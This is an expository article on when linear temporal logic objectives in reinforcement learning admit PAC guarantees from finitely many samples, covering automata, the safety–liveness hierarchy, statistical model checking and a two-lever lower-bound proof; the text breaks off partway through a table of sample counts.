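# Learning temporal logic objectives from samples: PAC-learnability and computability

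## Background: objectives, temporal logic and guarantees from samples

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions in an environment and observing the results. Designers usually specify the program's objective with a reward function, which assigns a number to every state, and the program maximises the total it collects over time. They can instead write a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), such as "eventually reach the goal and never step on water". Every infinite sequence of events either satisfies or violates the formula, and the program looks for the behaviour with the best chance of satisfying it.

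The formula usually expresses what the designer meant more closely than a table of numbers does. However, its truth can depend on an infinite future, while a learner sees only finitely many steps. Ordinary discounted rewards do not have this problem. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) determined for which formulas finitely many steps are enough, under one standard meaning of "enough". Most of the definitions below come from that paper and its successors.

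### What "learning an objective" can mean

People use the phrase for three tasks that have little in common beyond the formula.

One is estimation. The behaviour of the system is already fixed, somebody has written the formula, and the only unknown is how often the system satisfies it. Statistical model checkers answer this by simulation. Each run is a trial that comes out 1 or 0, so the problem is the same as estimating the bias of a coin. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, survey the methods that really deliver the confidence they promise. The simplest rests on a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959: with

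k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs, the observed frequency lies within ε of the true probability with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 that comes to 18,445 runs, however large the system is. There are catches. The checker has to fix k in advance, because stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow enough breaks the guarantee. And each run has to be long enough to score. For "reach the goal within 100 steps", 100 steps will do. For "eventually reach the goal", a run that has not got there yet still might, and the checker can end it only after establishing that the system has entered a set of states which it cannot leave and which contains no goal. Establishing that takes outside information, such as a lower bound on the transition probabilities. So the infinite future makes trouble even when there is nothing to optimise.

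The main question is policy learning. The designer writes the formula, but the program is not given a description of how the environment responds to actions. It collects samples and returns a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula should be close to the best possible. Estimation alone is not enough, because even the six-tile world described below has 15,625 deterministic policies that depend only on the current tile, and infinitely many that use memory.

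Formula inference is a different problem, in which the formula itself is unknown and the task is to find the smallest one that fits given examples of good and bad behaviour. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) surveys this problem. According to *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026), it is NP-complete (no known algorithm is fast on every instance) for almost all standard fragments of LTL.

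### A world of six tiles

*On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (Yang, 2025) illustrates the definitions with a robot on a slippery grid that has a goal and some water. Here is a version small enough to work out by hand.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | start | middle | goal |
| Bottom row | ledge | water | shore |

The robot can try to move up, down, left or right, or stay put. A move up, left or right works as intended with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot slides one tile down. Moving down and staying put always work as intended. A move or slide into the edge of the grid leaves the robot where it is.

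This is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set S of states (the tiles), a finite set A of actions (five here), an initial state s₀, and a function P that gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of landing in s′ after taking action a in state s. P depends only on the current state and action, so how the robot got to the middle tile does not affect where it slides next.

A policy is a rule that uses the whole history so far to pick the next action, possibly at random. One example, which we call the crossing policy, goes right from the start and middle tiles, goes up from the ledge, and stays at the goal once there. Running a policy in an MDP produces a trajectory, which is the infinite sequence of states, together with the actions where they are needed.

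Since the environment is random, a policy produces a probability distribution over trajectories. The probability of a finite beginning is the product of the probabilities of the actions and transitions along it. Under the crossing policy, a trajectory begins with start, middle, goal with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and with start, ledge, start, middle, goal with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.073. These probabilities extend to a unique probability measure over infinite trajectories, a standard fact that *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) also builds on. This measure defines the probability that the robot never touches water, even though no finite beginning can show that it never will.

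Formulas contain propositions, such as *goal* and *water*, rather than tiles. A labelling function L specifies which propositions are true in each state. Here L(goal tile) = {*goal*}, L(water tile) = {*water*}, and L maps the other four tiles to the empty set. Because the labelling is separate from the formula, a designer can reuse the same formula on a larger grid or a different robot and change only L.

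An objective is a function that gives every trajectory a bounded real score, and the value of a policy is the expected score of its trajectories. Discounted reward is one such objective, the sum of γⁱR(sᵢ) over all steps i, for a reward function R and a discount factor γ below 1. A temporal logic formula defines another objective, which gives a trajectory a score of 1 if its labels satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise, so the value of a policy is the probability that its trajectory satisfies the formula.

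For "eventually reach the goal and never step on water", the crossing policy has satisfaction probability 0.9. The robot reaches the middle tile with probability 1, since a slide to the ledge only delays it, and then makes a single risky move. No policy does better, because the only dry route to the goal crosses the middle tile and the last move always has a 0.1 chance of ending in water. A policy that never leaves the start tile keeps the robot dry but has satisfaction probability 0 because the robot never reaches the goal. V_opt denotes the best value that policies can reach or approach, here 0.9. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is at least V_opt − ε.

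### Linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for reasoning about programs, and it is still the standard language for specifying systems that run forever. Let w be the sequence of label sets that a trajectory produces, w[0] its first element, and w[i:] the sequence without its first i elements. The exact meanings are as follows.

- w satisfies a proposition *a* if *a* is in w[0].
- w satisfies ¬φ if it does not satisfy φ, φ ∧ ψ if it satisfies both, and φ ∨ ψ if it satisfies at least one.
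- w satisfies X φ ("next") if w[1:] satisfies φ.
- w satisfies φ U ψ ("until") if there is some j ≥ 0 such that w[j:] satisfies ψ, and w[k:] satisfies φ for every k below j.
- w satisfies F φ ("eventually") if w[j:] satisfies φ for some j ≥ 0. This is shorthand for true U φ.
- w satisfies G φ ("always") if w[j:] satisfies φ for every j ≥ 0. This is shorthand for ¬F ¬φ.

The future includes the present, so F *goal* holds on a trajectory that begins at the goal. The formula φ U ψ fails if ψ never becomes true, even if φ holds forever, but φ has to hold only until ψ first does. The robot may therefore enter water after reaching the goal under ¬*water* U *goal*, but not under F *goal* ∧ G ¬*water*.

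Many textbook control problems translate directly into temporal logic. Yang and colleagues give the formulas for Cart-Pole, Mountain Car and Pendulum, and the rest of this table comes from Yang.

| Task | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | A pole on a moving cart always stays upright | G *up* |
| Mountain Car | A car eventually gets to the top of a hill | F *goal* |
| Pendulum | A pendulum eventually stands upright and remains so | F G *up* |
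| Gridworld | Reach the goal, never touch water | F *goal* ∧ G ¬*water* |
| Taxi | Pick up passenger 1, then passenger 2, and never run out of fuel | F (*pickup1* ∧ F *pickup2*) ∧ G *fuel* |
| System monitor | Run health checks again and again, forever | G F *check* |
| Assembly arm | Drop the item exactly two steps from now | X X *drop* |

The order of nested operators changes a formula's meaning. A pendulum that swings up and falls back forever satisfies G F *up*, because after every moment it will be upright again, but violates F G *up*, because it never reaches a moment after which it stays upright forever. Some of these formulas, like the one for the assembly arm, need only a fixed number of steps to check, but most do not.

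LTL also has limits. Yang points out that it cannot express "reach the goal without stepping on water, then retrace your steps". It can express "reach the goal within 15 steps", but the formula is long.

### Automata, and how memory becomes state

Checking a formula directly from the definition means inspecting infinitely many suffixes of w, but an automaton can check it with finite memory. A deterministic automaton has finitely many states, including a start state, and reads the label sets one at a time. Its current state and the next label set determine its next state. For F *goal* ∧ G ¬*water*, the three states *searching*, *arrived* and *wet* are enough. The automaton starts in *searching*. If the next label set contains *water*, it moves to *wet* and stays there. Otherwise, it moves from *searching* to *arrived* when the set contains *goal*.

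An infinite sequence has no last label, so acceptance depends on which states the automaton visits infinitely often rather than on a final state. Under a Büchi condition, the designer marks some automaton states, and the automaton accepts a trajectory if its run visits a marked state infinitely often. Marking *arrived* captures the gridworld formula exactly, because a run that visits *arrived* infinitely often has reached the goal and never hits water.

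Deterministic Büchi automata cannot handle some formulas, such as F G *up*. Suppose one accepted exactly the sequences that satisfy this formula. Any sequence that ends in an endless run of *up* satisfies it, so after any finite prefix, the automaton must pass a marked state if it reads *up* enough times. We can therefore build a sequence by repeating *up* until the automaton passes a marked state, adding a single fall, and alternating these two steps forever. This sequence contains infinitely many falls, so it violates F G *up*, but the automaton accepts it because the run passes marked states infinitely often.

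A Rabin condition fixes this. It consists of pairs of sets of states, each pair with a bad set and a good set. The automaton accepts if, for at least one pair, the run visits the bad set only finitely often and the good set infinitely often. Two automaton states are enough for F G *up*, "yes" if the latest label set contained *up* and "no" if it didn't. The bad set contains "no" and the good set contains "yes". Every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin automaton, and these automata are the usual choice in verification, as *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) explains.

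For learning, they prefer a different automaton, the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which is deterministic except for a guess before it enters its final part. For F G *up*, the guess is that the pendulum stays up from now on, and any later fall makes the run rejecting. General nondeterministic automata are unsuitable for control because resolving their choices well can require knowledge of future events.

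The automaton also lets a policy work without an explicit history. Suppose the robot's task is now "reach the goal, come back to the start, and never touch water", or F (*goal* ∧ F *start*) ∧ G ¬*water*, with the start tile now labelled *start*. On the middle tile, the robot should go right on the way out and left on the way home. A rule based only on the current tile cannot distinguish these two visits.

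The product construction solves this by pairing each environment state s with an automaton state q, which records how far the task has progressed. Taking action a moves the product from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s, a, s′) if q′ is the state that the automaton enters from q on reading L(s), and with probability 0 otherwise. The environment itself is unchanged. The return-trip formula needs four automaton states (*outbound*, *homebound*, *home*, *wet*), so the product has 24 states, including (middle, *outbound*) and (middle, *homebound*). A policy on the product can send the robot right in one of these and left in the other. It then satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is the best possible, because the robot has to leave the middle tile twice and each departure has a 0.1 chance of ending in water.

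This works in general. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) states the result for limit-deterministic automata, whose nondeterministic choices become extra actions for the policy. If a policy depends only on the current product state and maximises the probability of meeting the Büchi condition, it yields a finite-memory policy in the original environment that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

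If P were available, standard planning algorithms could efficiently compute the optimal satisfaction probability, which equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. An end component is a set of states and actions within which a policy can remain forever and keep visiting every part. It is accepting if a policy that does this meets the acceptance condition. In the product for the original gridworld formula, staying put at (goal, *arrived*) is an accepting end component. Palasamudram and colleagues stress that, as a consequence, the set of product states that allow satisfaction with probability 1 depends only on which transitions exist, not on how likely they are. The exact probabilities matter only when the policy is trying to reach those states.

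A learner has neither. It does not know the probabilities, and in the basic setting it does not know which transitions exist.

### Two ways of drawing samples

A learner can only observe transitions, and results differ in how much freedom they give it to choose which ones.

With a generative model, the learner can pick any state and action and receive a next state drawn from P. It can request "middle tile, move right" a thousand times in a row. Yang and colleagues take this setting from a 1999 paper by Kearns, Mansour and Ng. In reinforcement learning proper, the learner can only take an action from its current state or reset to the initial state, an option that goes back to a 1994 paper by Fiechter. To test a move off the middle tile, the robot must first walk there, which takes about 1.23 moves on average from the start tile. The difference between the two settings is trivial on this grid,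 but it can be very large when the state of interest lies behind a long chain of unlikely transitions.

Yang gives a practical example of each setting. A simulator that can start from any configuration is a generative model, but a physical robot in unfamiliar territory is not. Resets are needed because the value of a formula is the probability of satisfying it from the initial state. Without resets, a learner that walked into the water on its third move could not find out what it should have done.

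Formally, both kinds of learner consist of a sampling algorithm, which maps the transitions seen so far to the next query, and a learning algorithm, which maps all the transitions to a policy. Acting with resets is a special case of querying a generative model, where the sampling algorithm queries only the current state or the initial one. The generative model is therefore the better setting for impossibility proofs, because an impossibility result for learners that can query any state and action also holds for learners that act with resets.

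*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what the learner knows beforehand from how it samples. A learner might know which transitions are possible and lack only their probabilities. It might also know a lower bound on the probabilities of the possible transitions. Under the basic PAC definition, it knows only the sets of states and actions, the initial state and the labelling.

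### The PAC guarantee

No learner can promise a perfect policy from random samples. It may be unlucky, and even an ordinary sample gives only approximate probabilities. "Probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 for learning from examples, makes room for both failures. Let T be a sequence of N sampled transitions, A(T) the policy that the learner computes from it, and V(A(T)) the value of that policy in the true environment. The guarantee is

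Pr[ V(A(T)) ≥ V_opt − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

for every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1 that the user may choose, with N depending on that choice. In words: with probability at least 1 − δ over the luck of the sampling, the learner returns a policy within ε of optimal. On the six tiles with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, at least nine learning runs in ten must end in a policy that reaches the goal dry with probability 0.85 or more.

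δ bounds the probability that unrepresentative samples lead the learner to return a bad policy, while 0.85 is the probability that a good policy satisfies the formula when run on the slippery tiles. The guarantee is also relative to V_opt. If the best policy in some environment satisfies the formula one time in ten, an ε-optimal policy may do slightly worse than that and still meet the guarantee.

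Whether a formula counts as learnable depends on how large N may be. In their first paper, published at IJCAI in 2022, Yang and colleagues call a formula learnable only if a single algorithm meets the guarantee in all environments and under all labellings, with N polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions. The coefficients of the polynomial may depend on the formula, so a formula can be learnable even if its automaton is large.

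The later definition, from *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023), does not require the bound on N to be polynomial. N only has to stay below C(1/ε, 1/δ, |S|, |A|) for some function C, so a learner that needs 2^|S| samples satisfies this definition but not the 2022 one. The requirement was loosened to isolate the question of whether any finite number of samples is enough, which is more basic than efficiency. The later definition also covers objectives that don't come from a formula.

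As printed, the 2023 definition requires a function C such that for every environment there exists an algorithm meeting the guarantee. Taken literally, this makes every objective learnable without samples, because for each environment we can pick an algorithm that ignores its data and outputs a near-optimal policy for that environment. The 2022 paper requires one algorithm for all environments. Only this order of quantifiers makes the definition meaningful, so it must also be the intended reading of the 2023 version.

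In both versions, the bound C does not take the transition probabilities as an argument, because the learner does not know them and could not use them to decide when to stop. A grid where the robot slips one time in ten and a grid where it slips one time in a billion have the same number of tiles and the same five actions, so a single N has to be enough for both.

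## Which formulas a finite piece of trajectory can decide

A learner on the slippery grid stops watching every trajectory after finitely many steps. For some formulas, finitely many steps are enough to decide whether the trajectory satisfies them. A prefix, meaning the first n label sets of a trajectory, confirms a formula if every infinite continuation satisfies it, and refutes the formula if every continuation violates it. If a robot goes start, middle, goal, its first three label sets confirm F *goal*. No prefix refutes F *goal*, since the robot may still reach the goal later. A prefix refutes G ¬*water* if it contains a step on water, but no prefix confirms G ¬*water*, since a later step may be on water.

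"Every continuation" includes sequences that the environment cannot produce. If the robot falls into a pit with no exit, someone with a map can conclude at once that F *goal* will never be satisfied. The learner has no map, so for now it can rely only on the formula to rule out continuations.

### The hierarchy

The standard classification comes from Manna and Pnueli's *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (1990). They start from a set L of finite sequences and require that all prefixes of an infinite trajectory lie in L, or at least one, or infinitely many, or all but finitely many. These four conditions define the classes safety, guarantee, recurrence and persistence, respectively. If L is the set of finite sequences whose last element contains *a*, the conditions are G *a*, F *a*, G F *a* and F G *a*. Boolean combinations add two more classes, obligation and reactivity. Yang and colleagues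 put a seventh class, the finitary formulas, at the bottom of the hierarchy. A formula is finitary if there is a number H such that any two trajectories with the same first H steps either both satisfy it or both violate it.

| Class | Which formulas belong | Example | Can a prefix confirm the example? | Can a prefix refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | The first H steps settle the matter | *a* ∧ X *a* | Yes, by step 2 | Yes, by step 2 |
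| Guarantee | Some prefix lies in L | F *a* | Yes, once *a* occurs | Never |
| Safety | All prefixes lie in L | G *a* | Never | Yes, once *a* fails |
| Obligation | Boolean combinations of guarantee and safety | F *a* ∧ G *b* | Never | Only if *b* fails |
| Recurrence | Infinitely many prefixes lie in L | G F *a* | Never | Never |
| Persistence | All but finitely many prefixes lie in L | F G *a* | Never | Never |
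| Reactivity | Boolean combinations of recurrence and persistence | G F *a* ∧ F G *b* | Never | Never |

A prefix of any length gives no information about whether a trajectory satisfies the formulas in the last three rows. Whatever the prefix, the trajectory satisfies all three formulas if *a* and *b* hold at every later step, and violates all three if both fail at every later step.

Every finitary formula is both a guarantee formula and a safety formula. All guarantee and safety formulas are obligation formulas, and the obligation formulas are exactly those that are both recurrence and persistence formulas. Negation turns a safety formula into a guarantee formula and a recurrence formula into a persistence formula, and vice versa.

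The "never" entries describe the examples and don't always hold for other formulas in the same class. For example, ¬*water* U *goal* is a guarantee formula, but a finite prefix can refute it by showing the robot getting wet before it reaches the goal. A robot that paces between the start and middle tiles forever also violates the formula, but no prefix can show this. Manna and Pnueli explain the difference by showing that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, where liveness means that every finite sequence has some satisfying continuation. Here the safety part is "no water before the goal" and the liveness part is F *goal*. An observer can detect a violation of the safety part from a prefix, but not a violation of the liveness part.

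Judging by a well-known 1998 collection of 55 specification patterns, designers seldom choose finitary formulas, the bottom class and the one that finite observation handles best. Spot's *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, a manual page for a software library that manipulates LTL formulas and automata, puts 37 of the patterns in safety, 12 in recurrence, two each in obligation and reactivity, one each in guarantee and persistence, and none in the finitary class. In a batch of 200 random formulas over two propositions, 59 are finitary, more than in any other class, but random formulas are a poorer guide to what designers want. The count is presumably so high because short random formulas often collapse into something trivial.

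### Why finitary means both safety and guarantee

One direction is easy. If the first H steps of a trajectory always determine whether a formula holds, then every satisfying trajectory has a prefix that confirms the formula, so it is a guarantee formula. It is also a safety formula, because every violating trajectory has a prefix that refutes it.

For the converse, suppose a formula is both. Then every trajectory has some prefix that decides the formula. But the lengths of these prefixes might have no upper limit, and a finitary formula requires a single H for all trajectories.

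Suppose there were no such H. Then there would be undecided prefixes of every length. The formula mentions finitely many propositions, so there are only finitely many possible first label sets, and at least one of them must begin undecided prefixes of every length. Once we fix that set, the same argument gives a second label set that keeps this property. Continuing forever produces an infinite trajectory whose prefixes are all undecided, a step known as Kőnig's lemma. This contradicts the assumption that every trajectory has a deciding prefix, so H exists.

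The finite number of label sets is essential. Suppose the first observation could be any whole number n, and the requirement were "*a* holds n steps later". The observer would know from the first observation how long to wait, so every trajectory would get a verdict, but no single H would be large enough for every n. This problem doesn't arise for LTL formulas because each has a finite list of propositions.

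We can say the same thing in terms of topology. Manna and Pnueli define the distance between two different sequences as 2⁻ʲ, where j is the first position at which they differ, so trajectories are close if they agree for a long time. A set is open if each of its members has a neighbourhood inside the set. Here a neighbourhood consists of all trajectories with a given prefix, so a set is open exactly when every member has a confirming prefix. The guarantee properties are therefore the open sets, and the safety properties, their complements, are the closed sets.

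A closed set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The set of trajectories that satisfy F *goal* is not closed. If the robot waits on the start tile for n steps and then walks to the goal, its trajectory satisfies F *goal* for every n. As n grows, these trajectories agree for more and more steps with the one in which the robot waits forever, so that trajectory is their limit, and it violates the formula.

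Recurrence properties are countable intersections of open sets. For instance, G F *a* is the intersection over all k of "*a* holds at least k times". A finite prefix can confirm any one of these conditions but never all of them. Persistence properties are countable unions of closed sets. A formula is finitary when the set of trajectories satisfying it is both open and closed. *On Bounded Specifications* calls these sets bounded and shows how to find a bound when the specification is given as a formula or an automaton.

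### Testing the definition

Whether a formula is finitary depends on the set of trajectories that satisfy it, not on how it is written. The formula F *a* ∨ ¬F *a* contains an operator about the unlimited future, but every trajectory satisfies it, so it is finitary with H = 0. Likewise, *a* ∧ F *a* is equivalent to *a* because the future includes the present, so one step decides it.

To test reliably whether a formula is finitary, one can build a deterministic automaton for it and merge all states from which every continuation leads to acceptance into one state, "yes", and all those from which every continuation leads to rejection into another, "no". The formula is finitary exactly when the automaton has no reachable cycle outside these two states, and H is then the length of the longest path from the start state to either of them. F *a* fails the test because its start state has a loop that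 the automaton follows as long as *a* stays false. F *a* ∨ ¬F *a* passes because its start state is already "yes". Spot's definition of its bottom class is nearly the same.

"*a* holds at some point in the first 100 steps" passes the test with H = 100, but LTL has no numbers, so the formula has to spell out the cases:

*a* ∨ X *a* ∨ X X *a* ∨ … , with 100 terms.

Written this way, the formula contains 4,950 copies of X. Nesting the terms as *a* ∨ X(*a* ∨ X(*a* ∨ …)) reduces this to 99. Yang and colleagues point to specification languages that express such bounded requirements briefly. These languages keep the good learning properties of finitary formulas because they describe the same sets of trajectories. Shorter notation does not shrink the automaton, which has to count steps and so needs 102 states, compared with two for F *a*. Its product with the six-tile world has 612 states instead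 of 12.

A subtler problem is that the number 100 is part of the objective, so the designer has to choose it before anybody knows how fast the environment permits progress. A hundred steps is ample on the six tiles. But on a grid where a move to the right works one time in a million, a persistent robot still satisfies F *goal* with probability 1 but almost never reaches the goal within 100 steps, so a good policy satisfies the bounded formula hardly more often than a useless one.

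LTL on finite traces (LTLf) is hard to classify and causes the most confusion. It has the same operators as LTL but evaluates them on a sequence that ends, so F *a* means that *a* occurs before the trace ends, and G *a* means that *a* holds until the trace ends. Every trace is finite, but whether LTLf objectives count as finite-horizon depends on what ends the trace.

If the environment stops every episode after at most T steps, and T is known in advance, then the first T steps settle any LTLf formula, so the formula is finitary. Often there is no such T, and the usual convention is then that the robot succeeds if some prefix of its trajectory, of any length, satisfies the formula. This puts the goal in the guarantee class, which is defined by the condition that some prefix lies in a language L. Each successful prefix is finite, but no single H bounds the length of them all. Accordingly,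 Palasamudram and colleagues treat LTLf goals as reachability goals, in which the policy must bring the product of environment and automaton into one of a set of target states, and they identify reachability with the open sets.

The convention also changes what formulas mean. If it is enough for any prefix to satisfy the formula, G *a* holds whenever *a* is true at the first step, because the one-step trace satisfies it. A designer who wants lasting safety has to write it another way, for instance by requiring *a* to hold until the task is done. Yang and colleagues listed LTLf with the LTL-like objectives whose learnability was still open in 2021, not with the finitary languages. For traces of unlimited length, the classification settles most of that question, because F *a* means the same under this convention as in ordinary LTL.

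### Estimating the value of one fixed policy

A formula's class matters even before the search for a policy begins. Under a fixed policy with finite memory, the environment becomes a Markov chain, a process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. If the policy uses memory, the state includes the contents of that memory. Let p be the probability that a trajectory of this chain satisfies the formula.

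A learner can estimate the probability that a finitary formula holds by simulating H steps, checking the formula, resetting and repeating. Okamoto's coin-tossing bound, a special case of Hoeffding's inequality, then applies unchanged, and for ε = δ = 0.05 it shows that 738 trajectories are enough. With H = 100, this takes at most 73,800 transitions, regardless of how many states the chain has or how rare its transitions are.

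For F *a*, there is no H at which the checker can stop. If it picks a length T anyway and counts the trajectories in which *a* occurs by then, two errors arise, which Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) treat separately in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*. The first is the difference between the observed frequency and the probability that *a* occurs within T steps, which Hoeffding's inequality bounds with high probability. The second is the difference between that probability and p, which more trajectories do not reduce.

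A chain with two states shows how large the truncation error can be. The chain starts in *wait* and at each step moves with probability q to *done*, where it stays. If q is positive, F *done* has probability 1. But the probability of reaching *done* within T steps is only 1 − (1 − q)ᵀ, which is about 0.001 when q is one in a million and T = 1,000. The checker runs its 738 trajectories, with a 48 per cent chance that none of them reaches *done*, and reports a probability near 0 with a margin of 0.05, although the true probability is 1. For G *wait*, the same trajectories give an estimate near 1, although the true probability is 0. Truncation always makes F formulas look harder to satisfy than they are, and G formulas easier.

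Letting the data decide when to stop does not help either. On the chain with q = 0, F *done* has probability 0, so a stopping rule that meets the guarantee with ε = δ = 0.05 reports a number close to 0 at least 95 per cent of the time. There is also some total number of steps n within which the rule finishes in 99 per cent of cases. If q is instead positive but so small that the chance of leaving *wait* during n steps is below 1 per cent, then in at least 93 per cent of cases the rule receives the same data as before and gives the same answer, which is now wrong by almost 1. Yang and colleagues used this difficulty to prove a theorem about choosing policies.

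### What the checker has to know about the chain

Ruling out an exit that the sample has not shown requires some information about the chain. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) sorts the available methods by the information they require. Checking bounded properties requires none. For reachability and until formulas, some methods require the full graph of possible transitions, and others require the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix, which measures how quickly the chain's behavior stops depending on its starting state. Computing that eigenvalue is as hard as the verification problem itself. An earlier method for all of LTL requires the number of states and the smallest nonzero transition probability, p_min. The paper's own method also covers all of LTL but requires only a lower bound on p_min.

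The checker detects when a run has entered a bottom strongly connected component, which is a set of states that the chain cannot leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. With probability 1, every trajectory of a finite chain ends up in one of these components and visits all of its states infinitely often. Once the checker has identified the component, it can decide F *a*. It can also decide any other LTL formula if it tracks the product of the chain with the formula's automaton.

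In their example, the property is reaching a state r, and a run has gone s, t, u, t, t, u, t, u, u, t. The states t and u seem to form a trap, but there might be a rare transition from u to r. If there is, the chain will eventually take it, which raises the probability of reaching r from 0.5 to 1. Suppose every possible transition is known to have probability at least 0.01. Then each step from t or u that stays within the set is weak evidence that the state it left has no exit. If a state does have an exit, the chance of missing it k times in a row is at most (1 − 0.01)ᵏ. Four such steps from a state therefore give only about 4 per cent confidence that it has no exit. Five hundred give 99.3 per cent, at which point the checker can end the run.

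A long run may pass through many sets that look like traps but aren't, so the method requires more visits each time a new candidate appears, which keeps the total chance of error under control. Daca and colleagues then use the verdicts to test whether p is above or below a threshold, with prescribed error rates outside a small interval around it. The required run length depends mainly on how soon the run reaches a trap and how large that trap is. The earlier method fixes its run lengths in advance, from a bound that grows like (1/p_min) to the power of the number of states. In many of their benchmarks, traps were small and runs reached them early, even in very large systems, and in those cases the new method usually greatly outperformed the earlier one.

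They call a lower bound on p_min a light assumption. It is light for a chemical reaction network or a program whose source code lists its random choices. I would be slower to grant it for a machine whose failures are rare and poorly understood, because nobody has measured the probability of the transition that matters there.

Knowing the graph instead gives only limited help. In the two-state chain, a checker that knows *wait* has an exit can run each trajectory until it reaches *done*, so 738 trajectories are still enough, whatever the value of q. But each takes 1/q steps on average, so the number of transitions, which is the measure used in the PAC definition, has no bound independent of q.

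### One learned model for every formula

Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can cause large errors in the satisfaction probabilities computed from them. This is a problem for the seemingly more economical approach of sampling the chain once, estimating all its transition probabilities, and using the estimates to compute the satisfaction probability of any formula. Suppose a state leads to *win* with probability τ, to *lose* with probability τ, and otherwise back to itself. F *win* then has probability ½. If the learner underestimates the first probability by η/2 and overestimates the second by the same amount, its model gives ½ − η/(4τ). With τ = 0.001 and an error of 0.0009 in each, the model gives 0.05 instead of 0.5, although the learner has found every transition and estimated each probability to within 0.001.

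No guarantee can cover all LTL formulas at once, even for a chain that only tosses a coin with probability b of heads. A learner that sees N tosses can receive only 2ᴺ different samples, so if it computes its estimate of b from the sample, it has at most 2ᴺ possible estimates. For nearly every real number b, none of these equals b. Let η be the distance from b to the nearest possible estimate, and consider the formula "among the first n tosses, the share of heads lies within η/2 of b". By the law of large numbers, for large enough n this formula has probability close to 1 in the real chain and close to 0 in the learned one, whichever sample the learner drew.

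That formula is finitary. The learner fails because the formula is chosen after the sample is drawn, with n set to magnify the error that remains after N tosses. If the designer chooses the formula first, 738 trajectories of n tosses each are enough to estimate its probability to within 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence.

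## Why infinite-horizon formulas have no finite-sample guarantee

A learner that cannot tell a dead end from a state with a rare exit has trouble estimating how often even one fixed policy satisfies F *goal*. When it has to choose between policies, the same problem rules out any finite-sample guarantee. Yang and colleagues proved in November 2021, in a paper published at IJCAI 2022, that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary.

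The "if" half is easier because a finitary formula amounts to a reward that arrives within H steps, and PAC algorithms for such rewards already existed. The "only if" half rules out a guarantee for nearly every formula designers want to write. Of the seven tasks in the table of textbook examples, only the assembly arm has a guarantee, because it has to drop its item exactly two steps from now. Earlier researchers had noticed slow learning on infinite-horizon objectives, and one group had described an environment where learning a particular objective fails, but nobody had determined exactly which formulas have the guarantee.

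### A hall with two levers

The proof starts with two environments that differ in one way. In both, a robot stands in a hall with two levers and pulls one at every step. Most pulls do nothing, but with probability p, a pull permanently moves the robot out of the hall, to the goal or into a pit depending on the lever.

| | Left lever | Right lever |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Goal with probability p, otherwise still in the hall | Pit with probability p, otherwise still in the hall |
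| World 2 | Pit with probability p, otherwise still in the hall | Goal with probability p, otherwise still in the hall |

The objective is F *goal*. The best policy is to keep pulling the left lever in World 1, or the right lever in World 2, until it works. The robot can pull as many times as it needs, so it reaches the goal with probability 1 however small p is, and V_opt is 1 in both worlds.

No policy does well in both worlds, because its two satisfaction probabilities always add up to 1. Let xᵢ be the probability that a policy π chooses the left lever on pull i, given that the robot is still in the hall. All the robot has seen by then is a row of pulls that did nothing, so xᵢ is the same in both worlds. The robot leaves the hall on pull i with probability p(1 − p)ⁱ⁻¹, whichever levers it chooses. If it leaves by the left lever, it reaches the goal in World 1, and if it leaves by the right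 lever, it reaches the goal in World 2. Hence

V₁(π) = Σ p(1 − p)ⁱ⁻¹ xᵢ and V₂(π) = Σ p(1 − p)ⁱ⁻¹ (1 − xᵢ),

where i runs from 1 upwards. When we add the two, xᵢ cancels and the total is Σ p(1 − p)ⁱ⁻¹. This is the probability that the robot leaves the hall at all, which is 1.

For example, a policy that always pulls left scores 1 in World 1 and 0 in World 2, and a policy that tosses a coin at every step scores ½ in each. A policy that was ε-optimal in both worlds would have a total score of at least 2 − 2ε, which exceeds 1 when ε is below ½. So for such ε, no policy is ε-optimal in both worlds.

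A policy with memory can in principle keep learning while it runs, but that doesn't help in this hall, because the first informative event also takes the robot away from the levers.

### How many pulls it takes

Suppose a learner receives N samples and must return a policy. If no sample shows an exit, the learner has seen only pulls that did nothing, and any such list of pulls is equally likely in World 1 and World 2. The learner therefore returns the same policy in both worlds, and that policy is ε-optimal in at most one of them. So in at least one of the worlds, a learner that has seen no exit fails at least half the time.

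The chance that N samples show no exit is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. In the less favourable world, then, the learner fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. The PAC guarantee allows a failure probability of at most δ, so (1 − p)ᴺ can be at most 2δ. Solving for N gives the lower bound of Yang and colleagues:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the bound comes to the following.

| p | Samples needed |
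|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
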